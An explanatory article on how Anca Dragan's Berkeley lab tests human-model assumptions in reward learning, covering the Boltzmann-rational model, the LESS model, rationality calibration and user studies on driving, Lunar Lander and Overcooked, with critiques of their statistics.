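# How Anca Dragan's lab tests assumptions about human feedback with real users

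## What a system assumes when it learns from people

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system infers what a person wants from the person's behaviour or feedback. The system infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much the person wants them, and then acts to score well. A designer could write the rule by hand instead, but designers tend to do this badly. Brown reports in *AI agents that do what we want* that the roboticist Anca Dragan illustrated the problem in a 2023 talk with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom pours water as ordered and floods the room because the spell contains no instruction to stop.

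A system that learns from people's choices must assume something about how those choices relate to what people want. This assumption is called the human model. If it does not match how people behave, a problem called misspecification, the system can learn the wrong reward function even from good data. Dragan's InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, checks such assumptions with user studies, in which recruited people interact with a system or make choices under controlled conditions. The lab adopted this practice from human-robot interaction.

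Dragan trained at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), dealt with robot motion that people can read. For example, an arm reaching for one of two objects should move so that a watcher can tell early which one it will grasp. In her profile on the conference-video site Underline, *Anca Dragan*, she describes getting AI agents to do what people want as a core problem of the InterACT Lab since it began. She helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab, consulted for the self-driving company Waymo, and became a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). She told Craig, Chari and colleagues (2017) in the interview *Dynamical Systems* that she was drawn to CHAI's subject because people who specify an objective inevitably overlook corner cases and new situations. She is now on leave from Berkeley to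 head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Someone who picks tea over coffee at a vending machine may prefer tea, or may prefer coffee but have pressed the wrong button or thought the coffee had run out. Behaviour depends on both what people want and how they act on it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Watching for longer does not separate the two. Someone who picks tea on 73 mornings out of 100 may have a slight preference for tea and choose carefully, or have a strong preference and choose carelessly.

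Dragan described the usual way out to Craig and colleagues. One starts from the hidden state and asks how the person would act if that state were the true one. She called the answer an observation model. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then reverses the direction:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the system's belief before the choice. The middle term is the human model, which a researcher has to supply or estimate from other data in which the person's wishes are already known. Dragan told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that AI systems should treat human input as "valuable observations about the true, underlying, desired objective". To do that, a system needs both a human model and a prior belief.

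A system that can act and ask questions while it learns still needs a model of how the person's actions relate to the reward. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, a doctoral thesis that Dragan co-supervised, Milli (2022) makes this point about assistance games, a framework that does not separate learning the reward function from acting on it.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

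The simplest human model holds that people always do what is best by their own reward function. Under that model a single slip rules out the true reward function altogether, and people slip often. The Boltzmann-rational model makes room for errors. Better options are exponentially more likely, but a person may pick any of them:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

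Here β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options have rewards 2 and 1, the person picks the better one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β)). That is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 100%. A negative β describes someone who favours the worse option.

With two options, the prediction depends only on β times the gap between the rewards. A gap of 1 with β at 2 gives the same prediction as a gap of 2 with β at 1. This is the ambiguity in the tea drinker example. A researcher who wants to know the size of a preference therefore has to fix β in advance or measure it separately.

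β also governs how much a system learns from one choice. Suppose a system starts with two equally likely possibilities: the person values the left-hand option at 2 and the right-hand one at 1, or the reverse. The person picks left. With β = 1, the probability of the first possibility rises to 73%, and a second left pick takes it to 88%. With β = 5, one pick is enough for 99.3%. Now suppose the person really chooses with β = 1 and the system assumes 5. About one pick in four is a slip, and if a slip comes first, the system ends up 99.3% sure of the wrong preference. The lab later studied how to calibrate β for different kinds of feedback.

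The formula comes from mathematical psychology, and Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace its development in *LESS is More*. R. Duncan Luce's choice rule, from the 1950s, gives each option a positive desirability, and a person picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total. If tea is twice as desirable as coffee, the person picks it twice as often. When desirability is the exponential of reward, this becomes the Luce-Shepard rule. Roboticists call it the Boltzmann model when the options are trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as the path of a robot arm. As in Luce's rule, the odds between two options depend only on those two. That is plausible for a few distinct drinks but less so for robot-arm paths, where countless alternatives are nearly identical.

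*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this pattern of human error from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some average amount, ε. Many probability distributions fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no further information, which is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower β for a larger ε. The model is therefore a sensible default when only the average size of people's errors is known. The derivation is not evidence that people err in this way, and if they err consistently in one direction, ε does not capture that.

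### One assumption for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues also applied the model much more widely. Researchers had by then built separate methods for learning from many sorts of human behaviour, and the paper treated most of these behaviours as choices in which a person picks approximately the best option from a set. To apply this scheme, a designer specifies the options, even if nobody ever listed them. The designer also specifies a "grounding", which translates each option into a trajectory, because the reward function scores only trajectories.

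| Feedback | Options the person had | Trajectory behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: saying which of two trajectories is better | The two trajectories on show | The one the person picked |
| Demonstration: showing the desired behaviour | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one the person showed |
| Correction: pushing a moving arm | Every push the person could have given | The arm's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point |
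| Switching the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or finishing the planned path |

The off switch is the least obvious case. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing it as a comparison rather than just a command to stop now. The person could have let the robot carry on but preferred it to stand still, so the planned path probably has a lower reward than standing still, and the robot should avoid similar paths in future.

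Findings about people can shape how a system interprets their feedback. Earlier experiments had shown that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person had expected, whereas a naive method would treat it as a score.

The common form lets a system combine a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each depends only on the reward function and not on the others. The system can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In the paper's grid-world simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The simulations generated feedback from known reward functions instead of collecting it from participants, so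 the result shows the scheme's benefit when its assumption holds.

But every channel now depends on the same assumption. If people deviate from it in a consistent direction, demonstrations and corrections may mislead the system in the same way, and its confidence will grow with more evidence. A designer can also guess the unlisted options wrongly. Jeon and colleagues write that if the robot's model of the person is misspecified, adaptation might do "more harm than good" and leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

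Milli analyses a case in which the assumption fails outright. Some people expect to be tempted and restrict their options beforehand, like a diner who picks a restaurant with no dessert menu. A person immune to temptation would not need to do this. Milli shows that a system that models the diner as simply rational cannot recover the preferences the diner held before being tempted. A system that models the diner as foreseeing the temptation can recover them by asking for comparisons between whole menus, but someone must first notice that the rational model is wrong.

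### Treating the human model as a hypothesis

Dragan's lab is associated with treating the human model as a scientific hypothesis. Researchers work out what the model predicts people will do, recruit participants, and compare their behaviour with the prediction. Dragan used this approach before she turned to feedback. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models what an observer expects of a moving robot. In the thesis version, the model is again a Boltzmann distribution, in which the observer expects efficient trajectories more than wasteful ones.

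Dragan reports that the researchers recruited 432 people online and divided them between two experiments. In one, participants imagined how a character would reach for an object, then watched a video and rated how well it matched. The characters were a dot on a screen, a human, and a two-armed robot named HERB. The model's predictions held for the dot and the human but failed for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. In a last study, 16 people first watched HERB make a different reach, and 70% of them then chose the trajectory that best fit the model. That sample was small, but the interviews suggest that the model was wrong about what people believed the robot would do, which no simulation built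 on the model could have revealed.

In a later study that Chandrayee Basu ran, the researchers expected people to want an autonomous car that drives as they do. Dragan told Craig and colleagues that participants instead tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, while believing that the style they had picked was their own. A car that learned from its owner's driving might therefore learn a style the owner does not want.

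In *Anca Dragan*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Dragan explained the general view of human irrationality she drew from work of this kind. Roboticists, she said, "get away with pretty simple models until we don't". Her example of where simple models fail was Lunar Lander, a video game in which players try to land a spacecraft between two flags and mostly crash it. Players' commands are so erratic that a model of random error explains them poorly. Dragan suggested seeing people instead as "relatively rational, but just under different assumptions about the world". The players may have had a simplified physics in mind. Her group estimated which physics would best explain their commands, worked out where the players thought the craft was heading, and steered it there. People then managed to land it. She applied the same reasoning to someone choosing a film on Netflix who is still finding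 out what they like. Their pick is a poor guide to a settled preference, yet they are "doing the right thing under the things that they know".

One objection to this view is that a researcher who can attribute any belief to a person can make any behaviour look rational, so the resulting model of the person predicts nothing. The Lunar Lander work partly addresses this objection, because a badly wrong guess about the players' physics would have sent the craft to the wrong place. Temptation is harder to explain this way, since Milli's diner need not be mistaken about anything. Dragan was also cautious, calling the Lunar Lander result "not conclusive in any way" and wondering aloud what she could know "that 50 years of behavioral economics hasn't figured out".

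Dragan's lab aims to test assumptions before building on them, but it has not always worked in that order. In 2017 Dragan and her co-authors published methods for learning from comparisons (led by Dorsa Sadigh), from physical corrections (Andrea Bajcsy) and from hand-written reward functions treated as evidence (Dylan Hadfield-Menell). In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues added a method that learns from the state in which people have left a room. All four methods relied on some version of the assumption that people choose approximately rationally. *LESS is More*, published by Bobu and colleagues in January 2020, was the lab's first direct comparison of the Boltzmann model's predictions with participants' choices of trajectory, and it found a mismatch. A month later, Jeon and colleagues published the formalism that extends the model to most kinds of feedback. They thank Bobu for comments on the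 manuscript but do not cite *LESS is More*.

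## Designing a study that tests one assumption

Bobu and colleagues found the mismatch by running an ordinary experiment of the kind taught in human-robot interaction courses. Dragan teaches the method herself. *Review of Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction (CS 294-115) at Berkeley*, a student's account of her 2016 graduate course, describes lectures on experimental design, motion planning and learning from demonstrations. Two students presented each research paper, one speaking as if they had written it and the other criticising it. Andrea Bajcsy, who led the lab's work on physical corrections, now teaches human-robot interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, and the schedule for her course, *Human Robot Interaction* (2025), lists *LESS is More* among the readings on alignment.

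In the slides *Experimental Design*, Bajcsy divides a study into five steps: define the question and hypothesis, design the study, carry it out, analyse the data and draw conclusions. For a test of a human model, most of the difficulty is in the first two steps.

### From an assumption to a prediction

A researcher has to name the assumption narrowly enough that people's behaviour could contradict it. "People are approximately rational" is too loose. Bobu and colleagues tested one property of the Boltzmann-rational model: it counts every option separately, however similar some of them are. If a vending machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and a person likes both equally, the model gives tea a 50% chance. If the owner adds two more buttons for the same coffee, the model gives tea 25%, although the person is still choosing between tea and coffee. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed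 out this problem in 1960.

A designer can merge duplicate buttons but not paths that vary continuously, and some regions contain far more paths than others. A path across open space has many more close variants than one squeezed between two obstacles.

Bobu and colleagues proposed a rival model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

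P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward of the trajectory) ÷ (its total similarity to all trajectories, itself included)

Two trajectories are most similar when they have the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle. Similarity falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge, and an automatic procedure sets the curve's width. LESS gives three identical trajectories a third of the usual weight each, so together they count as one. If no two trajectories resemble each other, LESS makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann model. LESS adapts a rule by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as "green", and then one of the options that have it.

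A study needs a rival model because any simple model of people is wrong to some degree, and testing one model alone can show little more than that. In *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, Hoffman and Zhao (2020) tell researchers to name a fair baseline in every hypothesis and to write the hypothesis down before they collect data. They compare changing it afterwards to shooting first and then drawing the target around the hole. Bajcsy's slides suggest a standard wording, which states the effect that one thing will have on another. In this case, the researchers vary the number of similar routes to the right of an obstacle and measure the share of people who go left. The Boltzmann model predicts that this share will drop sharply as routes are added, and LESS predicts little or no drop.

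### A control trial in place of known rewards

Both models turn rewards into probabilities, but nobody knows the participants' rewards. Bobu and colleagues could ask people to cross a grid by a short route and avoid the obstacle in the middle, but people might also have other preferences, such as keeping well clear of the obstacle or liking the left side. A low share of left-hand choices might then reflect those preferences rather than the number of routes.

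The researchers solved this with a control trial. One group of participants saw a left-hand route and a right-hand route that mirrored each other, with the same colour, number of turns and number of tiles. They also saw a longer route straight through the obstacle, which served only to catch people who had not read the instructions. Of the people who passed that check, 47.5% went left. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of going left equal the ratio of the two routes' weights:

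0.475 ÷ 0.525 = 0.905

The left-hand route therefore has 0.905 times the weight of the right-hand one, whatever people's reasons. The researchers don't need to find out the rewards.

Another group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, as short as the original and with as many turns. If all three right-hand routes have the same reward, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left will be

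0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 3) = 0.23

LESS counts the three as one, so it predicts 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 1), or 0.475, the same as in the control trial. The observed share was 0.41.

Bobu and colleagues got the figure of 0.475 by treating the three right-hand routes as exact duplicates, although anyone looking at the grid could tell them apart. The experiment therefore tested LESS's central idea, that similar options share their weight, but not the bell curve it uses to measure how similar two routes are.

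### Who takes part, and who sees what

Researchers can show each participant one condition or all of them. Hoffman and Zhao generally prefer showing all of them, because each person serves as their own control and the study needs fewer people. But participants who see every condition get tired, gain practice and remember what they did before. Bobu and colleagues showed each participant only one grid. Someone who saw both might have gone left on the control grid and then gone left again out of habit, which would have looked like support for LESS.

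Separate groups require more people. Hoffman and Zhao calculate that a study with 15 people in each of two groups has only a 26% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between their averages. An 80% chance requires 64 per group. Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. They excluded three who failed the attention check, which left 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group. They don't report calculating the sample size they needed or pre-registering the study, which means filing hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data. Teachers now recommend both to beginners, for example in the University of Chicago's *Lab 1*, a course exercise in study design.

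Participants also needed an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier tasks, but this is a weak filter. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains, academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers and bots can keep a good record. Some researchers now include hidden checks for bots. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a team added an instruction to name hazelnut as one's favourite ice cream, written in white text on a white background so that bots could read it but people could not see it.

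The check in the LESS study was much simpler, and a person clicking at random on the test grid would have passed it four times out of five. Such a person would also have gone left in a quarter of the valid choices, close to the Boltzmann model's prediction of 0.23. Careless participants in the test group would therefore have made the model look more accurate than it was, so they cannot explain its failure.

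Fischer makes a broader complaint about experiments of this kind in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao. Fischer argues that a narrow view of method misses how an interaction develops, and that context, culture and expectations affect how people interpret a robot's signals. The grid study involved no robot or interaction, and each person made only one choice. This is enough to expose a flaw in a formula about choice, but it is poor evidence of how people behave with a real machine. Bobu and colleagues themselves call their data simplistic.

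### Why "not rejected" does not mean "confirmed"

Bobu and colleagues compared the observed choices with each model's prediction using a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. For each category, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected number of people and divides it by the expected number, then adds the results. Of the 37 people in the test group, 15 went left. The Boltzmann model predicts between 8 and 9, and LESS predicts between 17 and 18. The test gave 6.27 for the Boltzmann model (p below 0.05), so a gap this large would be unlikely if the model were right. It gave 0.72 for LESS (p = 0.4), a gap that would often occur by chance if LESS were right.

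The study's non-significant result does not confirm LESS. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as "an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that no difference exists". With only 37 people, many models would pass the same test. For example, a model that counted the three similar routes as one and a half would predict a share of 0.38, which is closer to the observed 0.41 than LESS's prediction. LESS itself would predict 0.38 if its similarity measure treated the three routes as partly alike.

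A researcher who wants to show that a prediction is at least approximately right needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then test whether the data rule out differences that large. Bobu and colleagues had no basis for choosing such a limit in advance, so they looked for the tightest limit their data could support, which was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model.

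These numbers measure the distance between two whole distributions. With only two outcomes, they correspond to about 16 and 28 percentage points in the share going left. The data therefore place the true share within 16 points of the LESS prediction, between 32% and 63%. LESS has the tighter limit, which supports the claim that it fits better than the Boltzmann model, but a 16-point margin is too wide to count as confirmation.

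The evidence against the Boltzmann model is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact when it comes from 19 people out of 40. If the share of people who prefer the left-hand route is higher in the wider population than in this sample, the Boltzmann prediction moves closer to the observed share. A likelihood-ratio test that treats both groups' shares as estimates gives a p-value of about 0.08, compared with about 0.01 in the original test. The results still favour LESS, but repeating the study with a few hundred people would be cheap and far more convincing.

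Both models predicted that people would split evenly among the right-hand routes, but participants favoured the one that ran furthest along the right-hand edge. When Bobu and colleagues repeated the tests on all four routes separately, they again rejected the Boltzmann model but not LESS (p = 0.12), though the equivalence limits moved closer together, to 0.29 and 0.36. They suspect that people cared about something neither model included, such as distance from the obstacle.

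### From predicting choices to inferring rewards

Bobu and colleagues also tested how well each model works for inferring rewards, first in simulation. They generated artificial demonstrations from eight known reward functions, half with LESS and half with the Boltzmann model, and then inferred the rewards with each model. Inference was more accurate when the robot used the model that had produced the demonstrations. Because this was true for both models, the simulation shows that the choice of model matters, but not which one describes people. The evidence that LESS describes people still comes from the online experiment.

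The simulations also show that a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, because the person could have taken many similar paths instead, and too much from one in a sparse region. In one example, two demonstrations came from a fairly crowded region and the rest from a sparse one. The Boltzmann robot gave almost no weight to the two from the crowded region and became confident of a single answer, while the LESS robot remained uncertain between two. The Boltzmann robot's answer happened to be correct, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it could just as easily have been wrong.

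LESS also depends on knowing which features make two paths look alike to a person. Bobu and colleagues generated more demonstrations in which similarity depended partly on a path's average position, and hid that feature from the robot. Inference was still better with LESS than with the Boltzmann model, but they treat this result with caution because LESS had generated the demonstrations.

They then used a real robot arm with seven joints. An arm has too many possible paths to add up, so the robot must estimate the denominator of either formula from a random sample of paths. A different sample can lead to a different conclusion about the same demonstration. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task they kept the mug close to the table, in another away from a laptop, and in a third away from their own body. For each demonstration, the researchers repeated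 the inference with ten different samples of paths and measured how much the ten results differed.

In the laptop task, LESS gave steadier results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000, the researchers found no difference between the models. The table task showed a similar advantage for LESS, but in the task about the person's own body the models differed only at 1,000 paths.

When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations of a task to learn what people want on average, the result reversed, and Boltzmann inference was steadier than LESS. Bobu and colleagues think Boltzmann inference was consistent because a few demonstrations from sparse regions dominated it every time. A steady method can still be wrong, and the arm study could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. The study gives a designer a reason to try LESS when there is one demonstration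 and little computing power, but it does not show that LESS learns people's preferences better.

### When people do not demonstrate what they want

LESS and the Boltzmann model both assume that a demonstration shows what the person wants, apart from some error. Basu's doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, identifies the same assumption behind the usual way of training self-driving cars. The driving study that Dragan described to Craig and colleagues, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), tested it directly. Fifteen students drove through a virtual landscape in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, then came back later to ride as passengers through parts of the same route. The car drove in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Each student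 experienced all four in random order and rated how much they would like each for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving.

The design could work only if people did not recognise their own recordings, but in a pilot some did. One recognised a stop at a junction and remembered braking too early because the brake was tight. The researchers then adjusted the brakes and steering and smoothed out the car's sideways wobble. They also changed the scenery and the other cars, reordered the driving tasks, and avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

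To compare styles, they calculated a defensiveness score from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in a turn. They also checked that the two artificial styles were aggressive and defensive as intended, and 13 of the 15 students scored between the two.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four driving tasks. The preference for more defensive driving was significant across all four tasks combined (p = 0.012), but on only two of them individually. On a third task, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

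People's beliefs about their own driving predicted their preferences much better. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the believed style were strongly correlated (r = 0.86). But between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style was theirs, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40. One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving exactly, said it left more room "than I would have probably".

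The study's finding of a general preference for defensive driving is tentative. The main test treated the answers from four tasks as about 60 separate observations, although they came from 15 people, so the p-value is probably too low. Participants also rated how much they liked a style and how familiar it seemed in the same interview, and someone who enjoys a ride may conclude that it resembles their own driving. The steps that disguised people's driving may have made it harder for them to recognise. The simulator also did not move, which makes speed harder to judge. The evidence is stronger for the narrower point that a person's driving can be a poor guide to how they want to be driven.

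If that is right, learning from demonstrations has a problem that neither LESS nor a different β can fix. Asking car owners which style they want may not help either, since many would ask for their own style and be mistaken about what it is. Basu and colleagues conclude that cars need other kinds of guidance as well as demonstrations. Comparisons are an obvious candidate, if people make them from the passenger seat. They would also have to cover different traffic situations, because the students' preferences changed between driving tasks.

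## Testing whether a better human model improves the result

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a human model needs to be accurate only about the behaviour that an interaction's success depends on, and that identifying that behaviour takes separate research. One of their examples is a tea-making task that Dragan studied with a robot and a human partner. People had to understand the robot's movements quickly, so a model of how they interpreted motion helped. A model of how they moved their own arms would have made no difference, because they could manage those movements themselves. A robot that hands people dishes from a rack does need a model of how people move their arms.

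Bobu and colleagues found that LESS predicted people's choices better than the Boltzmann-rational model, but did not show that a robot using LESS learns better rewards. Showing this requires comparing what the system learned with what the person wanted, which nobody can observe directly. Dragan's lab has dealt with this by telling participants what to want, using games with a known score, and simulating people.

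### Measuring how reliable people are

Researchers often fix the rationality coefficient β at one value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot along a good path may be much harder than saying which of two paths is better, so the same person may be much less reliable in demonstrations than in comparisons. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether using a separate β for each kind of feedback leads to learning better reward functions in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

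The researchers first give a person a known reward function and ask for feedback as if it were the person's own. This leaves β as the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, and they choose the value that makes the person's feedback most probable. For example, someone who picks the better of two options 95% of the time, when their rewards differ by one point, has a β of about 2.9. The robot then keeps this β fixed when it infers unknown reward functions.

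An estimate that is too high does the most damage. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is worse by 1. Under the true reward function, the probability of that choice depends on the β that the robot assumes:

| Assumed β | Probability of the slip under the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

The slip hardly counts against the true reward function when β is 0.1, but almost rules it out when β is 10. Correct choices do little to offset this, because at β = 10 they have a probability close to 1 under the true reward function and under any other function that ranks the options the same way.

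In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β made the robot behave worse, while underestimating it did little harm. They advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. They also give a proof that, if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a best explanation of the person's choices whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails in general when it is included. For example, if the true reward function places two options 1 point apart, a function that places them 2 points apart makes the correct choice more probable. The advice therefore rests mainly on the simulations, where a low β also made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though the robot behaved about as well.

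A low β can also lead a robot to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the robot assumed 1 for both. It therefore overestimated how much it would learn from demonstrations and underestimated how much it would learn from comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative even when β is the same for both, if it is low. An erratic person giving a demonstration can take any of many uninformative paths, whereas a comparison can offer two paths where either choice is informative. This qualifies the earlier result from Jeon and colleagues' simulations, in which demonstrations were the best place to start.

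### Seven people on a slippery grid

For their user study, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58 and paid them $105 in total. The screen showed participants a grid of coloured tiles and how many points each colour was worth. They gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. In a demonstration, they steered a dot with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the dot kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. In a comparison, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

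The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the reward functions, used it to infer the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested all five. Across the resulting 35 trials, the fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

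These p-values are probably too low, because the 35 trials came from only seven people. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose, so the study shows that fitting β can help when one kind of feedback is much less reliable than another, but not how common such differences are. Everyone gave all their demonstrations before their comparisons, so practice may have widened the gap in reliability.

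A lower fixed β might also have worked, but the study compared the fitted β only with a β of 1. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default to 0.5 in a simulation of short-sighted people, the results came closer to those with the fitted β.

The most important limit is that participants were pursuing points on a screen, and people may be more or less careful about something they actually want. Ghosal and colleagues say it is an open question how to estimate β without an assigned reward.

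### When people err in one direction

β describes random error, but people also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic about their chances. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with the focus on intense moments. When the simulated people had both of these biases, a robot using β = 1 missed 37% of the reward it could have gained over random behaviour. With a fitted β it missed 11%, and with the correct model of the biases 5%, though the margins of error were wide.

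Fitting β did not help when the human being modelled was optimistic. The β that best described an optimist under one reward function often did not suit another, so a β calibrated on known rewards could not be relied on for others. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann-rational model could not reproduce the behaviour well under any reward function.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases and a robot that treated them all as rational apart from random error. The robot's inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its original beliefs. This robot assumed a β of 10, so the kind of overconfidence that Ghosal and colleagues later described may have caused part of the problem. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed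 random error.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward function than a rational one. In a driving simulation, they gave a driver one of four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. The robot could benefit only because it knew how short-sighted the driver was.

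The researchers say they did not recruit participants because nobody can assign a person a bias, and people have several at once. They also could not have checked an inferred reward against the true one, since identifying the true one would have required assumptions about people's biases.

Mistaken beliefs are a kind of systematic error that the lab did test on people, in the Lunar Lander study that Dragan described on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) knew where players were trying to land and inferred the physics they had in mind by fitting settings such as engine power and game speed to their commands. With only one landing site, the method could have fitted any command by assuming that the player believed every button led there. So the researchers used nine sites, and a single set of beliefs had to account for the commands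 in all of them.

The game with the fitted physics ran more slowly than the real one, which matched the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity. Twelve participants landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often when software assisted them using the fitted physics. Their average agreement that they had landed between the flags rose from 1.92 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale.

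But the craft also moved 30% more slowly on average with assistance, and simply slowing the game down might have produced some of the same improvement. Reddy and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they compared assistance only with no assistance. They also tested whether inferred beliefs help a system learn rewards, but only in simulation, where the beliefs did help.

### Cooking with a partner

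A larger study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), tested whether an AI partner plays better with people if it has trained with a model of human play. The researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which everyone knows the reward. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it to earn 20 points for the team.

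AI systems had beaten experts at Go and other games after training only against copies of themselves. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help you in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, especially if one of them had planned around perfect play. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of partner: one trained with itself, one trained with a population of AI agents, and one trained with a program that imitated people. The researchers built that program from about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchen layouts.

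They used only half of the recordings to build this training model. They used the other half to train a human proxy, a program that imitates people and stands in for participants in a test. When paired with the proxy, the partner trained on human play did far better than the other two.

The researchers then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of partner. The kind of partner had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the partner trained on human play beat both of the others overall. It scored higher than both in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in two. The 224 is roughly the number of separate results used in the test. Since only 60 people took part, the analysis evidently counted each person's games as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

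The advantage was also smaller with real people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that this was because people adapt. In a layout called Cramped Room, partners that had trained without human data kept carrying soup along one route even if someone was standing in it. People learned to get out of the way, which the proxy could not do. This mainly helped the partners that were hardest to work with. The proxy test was also easier because the training model and the proxy were built from the same kind of recordings with the same learning method.

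A realistic human model could even hurt performance. The researchers built another partner that planned its moves by predicting the other player's. It did well in simulation when it had an exact copy of the proxy. When it had the training model instead, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse, because a planner that relies completely on its predictions can't recover when they are slightly off.

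Carroll and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for their main result. The imitation program behaved more randomly than an AI partner would, so training with it may have prepared the agent for a wider variety of situations, whether or not the program resembled people. They thought this unlikely, because training with a population of agents should also make an agent more robust but had not solved the problem. They could not rule it out, though, and proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts to test it.

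### Predicting people's habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) later used the recordings of people playing together to test the Boltzmann-rational model directly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* starts with the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the reward depends only on the length of the route, the Boltzmann-rational model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones.

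Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to policies instead. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person sticks to the one they have. Each action is evidence about which policy the person has, and Bayes' rule updates the prediction. After the person has taken route A for four days, policies that choose A are much more probable. There are too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate a varied sample of good ones.

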